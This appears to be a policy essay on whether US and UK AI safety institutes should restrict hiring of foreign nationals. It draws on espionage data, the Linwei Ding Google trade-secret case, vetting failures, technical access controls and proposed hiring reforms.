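These premises support vetting better than they support a ban on foreigners. If vetting works, officials can use it on a French engineer as well as an American one. A ban makes more sense if foreign ties are very dangerous and officials can't identify through vetting who will act on them, or if officials can't get the records they need to check a foreigner.

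### What there is to steal

There is little reason to restrict who works on research that an institute is about to publish, because nobody needs to steal it. There is more reason to restrict who tests unreleased models or does classified work. According to a NIST job notice, CAISI's cyber experts work closely with both AI developers and the national security community. A spy in one of these jobs might therefore learn secrets from both.

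An institute probably has less to steal than a lab. Its staff don't need a developer's training code or chip designs to test a model, and if they test it over a connection to the developer's computers, they never hold the weights either. But they may know how to defeat the safeguards on several competing companies' models, which nobody at a single lab is likely to know. The institute might therefore be the better target for a spy who wanted to misuse all the leading models rather than copy one.

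### Spies by country of birth

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) lists 1,485 people whom the authorities identified as spies on American soil from 1990 through 2019. About 60% were born abroad. The finding is more believable because it is awkward for Nowrasteh's employer and publisher, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors immigration.

The table shows the chance per year that someone born in each place was an identified spy.

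| Place of birth | All cases | Without arms-export cases |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 13.1 million | 1 in 25.8 million |
| All foreign countries | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 5.3 million |
| India | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 5.1 million |
| China | 1 in 404,000 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Iran | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 168,000 |

The right-hand column is more relevant to AI. More than half of the 1,485 identified spies had broken arms-export law, and many of those were selling weapons to Mexican drug cartels. Without them, people born abroad were about five times as likely as native-born Americans to be identified spies, and people born in China about 42 times as likely.

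Nowrasteh warns that identified spies may not resemble spies in general. Investigators find more spies where they look for them, and may overlook spies from friendly countries such as Israel and France. The authorities identified 17 Chinese-born spies from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. That rise presumably reflects both more spying and more investigation. Still, only an enormous bias could produce a 42-fold difference by itself, so the premise is probably true of China.

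The case for the restrictions is much weaker for close allies. Nowrasteh's figures show lower rates of espionage among people born in Britain and Canada than among native-born Americans. The method understates the rates for the foreign-born, because it counts every temporary visitor as part of the population and a tourist has little chance to steal anything. Still, CAISI can hire Tom from Ohio but not Helen, the British engineer in California, although these figures give no evidence that she is a greater risk.

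The figures also group people by birthplace, but the American hiring rules depend on citizenship. Mei, who was born in China and became an American in 2021, and Jun, who is still a Chinese citizen, both count as Chinese-born. CAISI can hire Mei but not Jun, and the table doesn't support treating them differently.

These chances look tiny because they cover whole populations, and most people have no access to secrets. If people with access were 1,000 times as likely to spy, an institute with 20 Chinese-born researchers could expect one identified spy about every 31 years, compared with about every 1,300 years for 20 American-born researchers. The multiplier is a guess, and it may not be the same for both groups. But even though most immigrants are honest, an official who worries about foreign ties isn't necessarily being irrational.

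### What vetting misses

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used a database kept by the Defense Department's personnel security researchers to study 209 Americans who had spied, 67 of whom began spying in 1990 or later. All 209 were citizens, so a citizenship requirement would not have excluded any of them.

Of those 67, 44 were born in the United States and 23 had naturalized. Naturalized people make up well under a tenth of American citizens, so their share of this group is further evidence that foreign ties matter. Divided loyalties were at least part of the motive for 17 of the 23 naturalized citizens and 13 of the 44 born in America. Nineteen of the American-born group also had foreign ties through business or professional connections.

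Vetting is supposed to find such people, but 37 of the 67 held a security clearance when they began spying. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for 17 years, during which she became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. Cuban intelligence had trained her for polygraph tests before she began. Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer with TS/SCI access, had an affair with a Chinese graduate student and gave her secrets about nuclear war plans. On the form where he had to report foreign contacts, he gave a man's version of her name.

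These cases show that an investigator who relies on what applicants disclose can miss a determined liar. They don't show that vetting is useless. Millions of Americans have held clearances since 1990, so 37 known spies is a small number, and nobody can count the people whom the checks kept out or deterred.

A check on a 28-year-old recruit is also a poor guide to what she will do at 45, after a divorce or a failed business. Half of the recent spies were 40 or older when they started, and only 16% were under 30. The continuous checks that American agencies now run should help detect debts and arrests, though they would probably not have caught Bishop.

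### The Linwei Ding case

The best-known theft of secrets from an AI company also began well after the thief was hired. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The material described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer.

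While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He told investors that he could adapt Google's designs to make a new AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of that proof, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Courthouse News reported that Chhabria thought it "too great a leap" to infer from Ding's dealings with Chinese state bodies one November that he had meant to help them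 the previous spring.

The theft convictions stood, and Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). The judge considered the zero to six months suggested by the sentencing guidelines too little (Rosen, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

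A citizenship rule would have kept Google from hiring Ding, but it would also have excluded a large share of the company's researchers, nearly all of whom presumably stole nothing. A background check in 2019 might have found nothing, because Ding began stealing only three years later, when a Chinese startup was trying to recruit him.

The case is weak evidence about government posts. An evaluation institute wouldn't normally hold chip blueprints, and a list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards would be little use to someone founding a company and would interest intelligence services and criminals more than investors. One theft also can't show how common thefts are, but this one shows that an engineer at a very capable technology company could copy secret files for about a year and still have them months later. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft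 convictions stand* credits Google with detecting and reporting the theft, but the engineer had already taken the material. An institute shouldn't assume that its security is better than Google's.

### Cheaper safeguards

An institute can limit what any one person could take. It can keep models on the developer's computers, block personal cloud accounts, log every download and require a second person to approve large transfers. It can also make staff declare outside jobs, which Ding hid from Google. The big advantage of these measures over a citizenship rule is that they also work against disloyal citizens.

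Technical controls such as download logs work best for large amounts of information. A model's weights can fill many hard drives, and Ding needed thousands of pages to describe Google's hardware. But a method for getting a model to help with a chemical weapon might fit in a paragraph, and a researcher can memorize it without leaving any record in a download log. Much of what a red team knows is short enough to memorize, which is the best argument for vetting its members.

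Some knowledge of a model's weaknesses soon loses its value, because an attack stops working on that model once the developer fixes the weakness it exploits. An institute could therefore keep a new recruit away from unfixed weaknesses for a few months, since this information stays sensitive only for weeks. Access controls are a poor substitute for a clearance when the secrets are intelligence sources or weapon designs, which stay sensitive for decades.

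How much restriction makes sense depends on how much a foreign hire raises the chance of a serious leak and how much that leak would cost, and nobody knows either number. Suppose a leak would cost $500 million in damage and lost cooperation. If hiring one more foreign researcher raises the chance of a leak by 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected cost is $500,000 a year, more than almost any government salary. If the added chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is $5,000 a year, which is too little to justify turning away a good researcher.

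### The case against the restrictions

Opponents of the restrictions can make four claims about AI evaluation in particular:

1. The rules exclude experts whom the institutes can't easily replace.
2. Delay drives away people who would have passed.
3. Most evaluation work involves nothing classified.
4. The labs already trust foreign nationals with the same models.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that most of the people the US government would need in an AI crisis work outside government. A defender of the rules can reply that an institute needs a few dozen researchers, and that even a citizens-only rule leaves hundreds of eligible people at the labs. This argument works for ordinary engineering posts, but not for skills that only a handful of people have, which are the skills the institutes most need from the labs.

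The harm from a missing expert is also harder to see. If a foreign recruit leaks a model's weaknesses, newspapers will report it and somebody will lose a job. But the institute may never find out that a test missed a dangerous ability because nobody on the team knew how to elicit it. Officials therefore have more reason to fear a leak than a missed ability, even when the missed ability would do more damage.

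Delay is a serious problem for anyone with other offers. The Institute for Law & AI found that TS/SCI access can take more than a year. An official could answer that the state's secrets still need protecting when vetting is slow, and that most recruits can start unclassified work long before a final decision. That is fair when a notice lets people obtain a clearance after they are hired. It doesn't help with the CAISI notices that require a current clearance, because a lab researcher without one can't begin vetting through those jobs.

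The claim about unclassified work is the strongest of the four, though it doesn't prove that foreigners should have free access to everything unclassified. Supporters of the restrictions can point to safeguard weaknesses, which are usually unclassified but still dangerous. They can also argue that someone hired for harmless work may overhear colleagues discussing sensitive work. These are reasons to vet people for sensitive unclassified posts and to separate teams, but not to require citizenship from someone who studies statistical methods for a public report. UK AISI recruits red team researchers of any nationality and manages the risk person by person, so a ban isn't the only workable policy.

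Anjali's employer trusts her to work on its models, so keeping her out of CAISI does little to protect that company. But CAISI would also give her access to the models of her employer's competitors. Companies do misjudge employees, as the Ding case shows, but they mainly lose their own property when they do. An institute that made the same mistake could lose the cooperation of every developer at once. CAISI could limit the risk by letting a foreign researcher see only one developer's unreleased model at a time, but that would make her less useful for comparing models.

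### Fairness to people with family abroad

Refusing a researcher a clearance because her parents live in Chengdu may be prudent, but it penalizes her for a foreign government's behavior. She has done nothing wrong and can't change where her parents live.

One reason adjudicators give for caution is that a foreign government could threaten an applicant's relatives. The American record supports this concern less than one might expect. Herbig found that coercion was not the main motive of anyone who began spying in 1980 or later. In earlier decades, communist governments used relatives trapped in Eastern Europe as leverage, and spy agencies threatened to expose gay people.

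There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on that record. Vetting may have kept many of the people most exposed to threats out of secret work, so their absence from the database could mean that vetting worked. And China can reach Mei's parents today, much as East Germany could reach the relatives of people in the West. But there is better evidence for willing help than for coercion through relatives. Divided loyalties were a motive for three-quarters of the recent naturalized spies, so investigators may learn more by asking how Mei feels about each country than by counting her relatives.

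The data don't support suspicion based on ancestry alone. Nowrasteh found only five native-born Americans of Chinese ethnicity among the identified spies, about 0.9% of native-born spies and slightly less than their share of the population. More than a third of the people who spied for China (99 of 276) were not ethnically Chinese, including 58 white Americans born in the United States, so investigating only ethnically Chinese employees would have missed them.

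Suspicion can also affect whom prosecutors charge. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The remark was not a ruling, and Ding did steal the files, but it is some reason to treat counts of Chinese spies, including Nowrasteh's, with caution.

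Refusal rates by country of origin would help show whether adjudicators treat people like Mei fairly, as long as the comparison is between applicants with similar ties. A high refusal rate for people born in China could come from prejudice, or it could arise because more of them have parents there, which the guidelines tell adjudicators to consider. The useful comparison is between Mei and an American-born applicant whose parents have retired to Chengdu.

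Even when a government is right to refuse a researcher clearance, it can limit the effect on her. It can give its reasons and hear her appeal, as American rules already require, and it can offer her work that needs no clearance. Requiring TS/SCI access for a mostly unclassified job rules out that last option for no good reason.

### Pay, shares and slow hiring

Low pay and slow hiring also keep lab researchers away, in addition to citizenship and vetting requirements. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what even a median AI specialist can earn in industry. The paper also criticizes federal hiring as slow and bureaucratic, which is notable because the institute is close to the Trump administration and has no obvious wish to expand government.

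CAISI also has very little money for hiring. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that CAISI has about $15 million for fiscal 2026, made up of its $10 million budget and part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP also estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $15 million would cover about 43 researchers if CAISI spent nothing on computing power or office staff. Carrying out all of CAISI's tasks under the administration's AI plan would cost $84 million.

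The White House seems to accept part of this argument. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), and the president's fiscal 2027 budget requests $27 million.

Having to sell shares may deter a lab researcher more than a government salary does. The Institute for Law & AI warns that few people will sell their stock or options for a short stint in government, and that restrictions after they leave could interfere with later jobs. For someone with $5 million in unlisted shares, those rules may matter more than a five-month wait for a clearance.

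A rough comparison suggests the citizenship rule is a large barrier even next to pay. Of the 1,000 lab researchers in the earlier estimate, about 420 could take an unclassified CAISI post. If one in 20 of them would accept the pay, CAISI would get 21 recruits. Opening those posts to every nationality would raise the number to about 47. To recruit that many from citizens alone, CAISI would have to make the job attractive enough for 11% of them to accept, more than double the original rate.

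But CAISI couldn't afford 47 more researchers, and at the end of September none of its teams was hiring. While that lasts, a bigger budget would help hiring more than any change in the rules. Low pay and the eligibility rules also affect different people. A higher salary might persuade Tom to leave his lab, but it wouldn't make Anjali eligible.

UK AISI accepts technical staff of almost any nationality and has grown to about 200 people. It is hard to say how much of its success in hiring comes from its looser rules, because it also has far more money than its US counterpart. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget.

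### Reforms

The easiest change would be for CAISI to revise its job notices to require a current clearance only for posts that use classified material from the start, and let other recruits obtain one later. A few would fail vetting after months on the payroll, but that seems much less harmful than excluding nearly everyone at the labs.

Faster vetting would also help. The Institute for Law & AI proposes hiring more investigators, granting more interim clearances, and running checks in parallel. It also wants agencies to accept each other's clearances, but few lab researchers have one to transfer. More investigators wouldn't shorten the wait for adjudicators, and interim clearances would mostly help people like Tom.

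The same proposals include clearer rules on past drug use, such as a shorter look-back period or more waivers for people with rare skills. This change is easy to support because prior drug use is common enough in Silicon Valley to put people off applying, and predictable rules would let them judge whether their history would disqualify them. Applicants would still need to be honest about their drug use, because someone who lies about it may lie about other things.

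The most ambitious idea is to clear lab staff before the government needs them. The Institute for Law & AI wants a national AI reserve corps of pre-vetted experts who would train together and join the government for short periods in a crisis. They would have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The suggested homes for the corps are NIST, the White House and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

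This would solve the problem of delay better than any faster process could, because the vetting would be finished before the crisis began. But it would produce few people. Of the roughly 440 citizens in the pool of 1,000, perhaps one in ten would volunteer, and about 29 of those 44 could get a Top Secret clearance within a year. If the crisis involved a model from a lab that employed a third of those 29, conflict-of-interest rules could reduce the number to about 19. Employers might also resist releasing staff during a crisis, when they needed them most.

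Having nineteen cleared experts available on the first day of an emergency would still be very valuable, and the government could start with a small trial. The case for a reserve corps is weaker for routine testing, where CAISI needs people every week. A corps also would not help foreign researchers if its members need full clearances.

Wider hiring powers could help some lab researchers. The Institute for Law & AI suggests creating a special hiring authority for AI security experts or letting companies lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. A new authority from OPM could avoid the competitive hiring rules but not the appropriations pay restriction, so Congress would have to act before it could help Anjali. A loan from her company might avoid the pay restriction, since the lab would keep paying her, but it would create the same conflict of interest as a DeepMind engineer on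 loan to UK AISI.

Retainers for outside experts are a more modest version of the same idea. The Institute for Law & AI describes "zero-hour" arrangements, in which an agency would sign a contract in advance and call on the experts only when it needed them. A contractor could also keep a pool of cleared staff. Retainers are quicker to set up than a corps, and could include foreigners for unclassified work.

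The most direct reform for noncitizens is still for Congress to exempt some of CAISI's technical posts from both citizenship rules. The exemption could cover published research and confidential testing, and leave classified work to people with clearances. Congress could start with citizens of close allies, because investigators can check their records and there is little evidence that they pose extra risk. That would help Helen at once but leave out Anjali and Jun. Jun could reasonably object, because he plans to become an American and Helen is going home.

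Britain's equivalent problem is its residence requirement. UKSV could let applicants meet it with years spent in countries whose police and employers will answer its questions. The checks would take longer and cost more, but UK AISI could then clear a returning engineer while her knowledge of frontier models was still current, instead of waiting until 2032.
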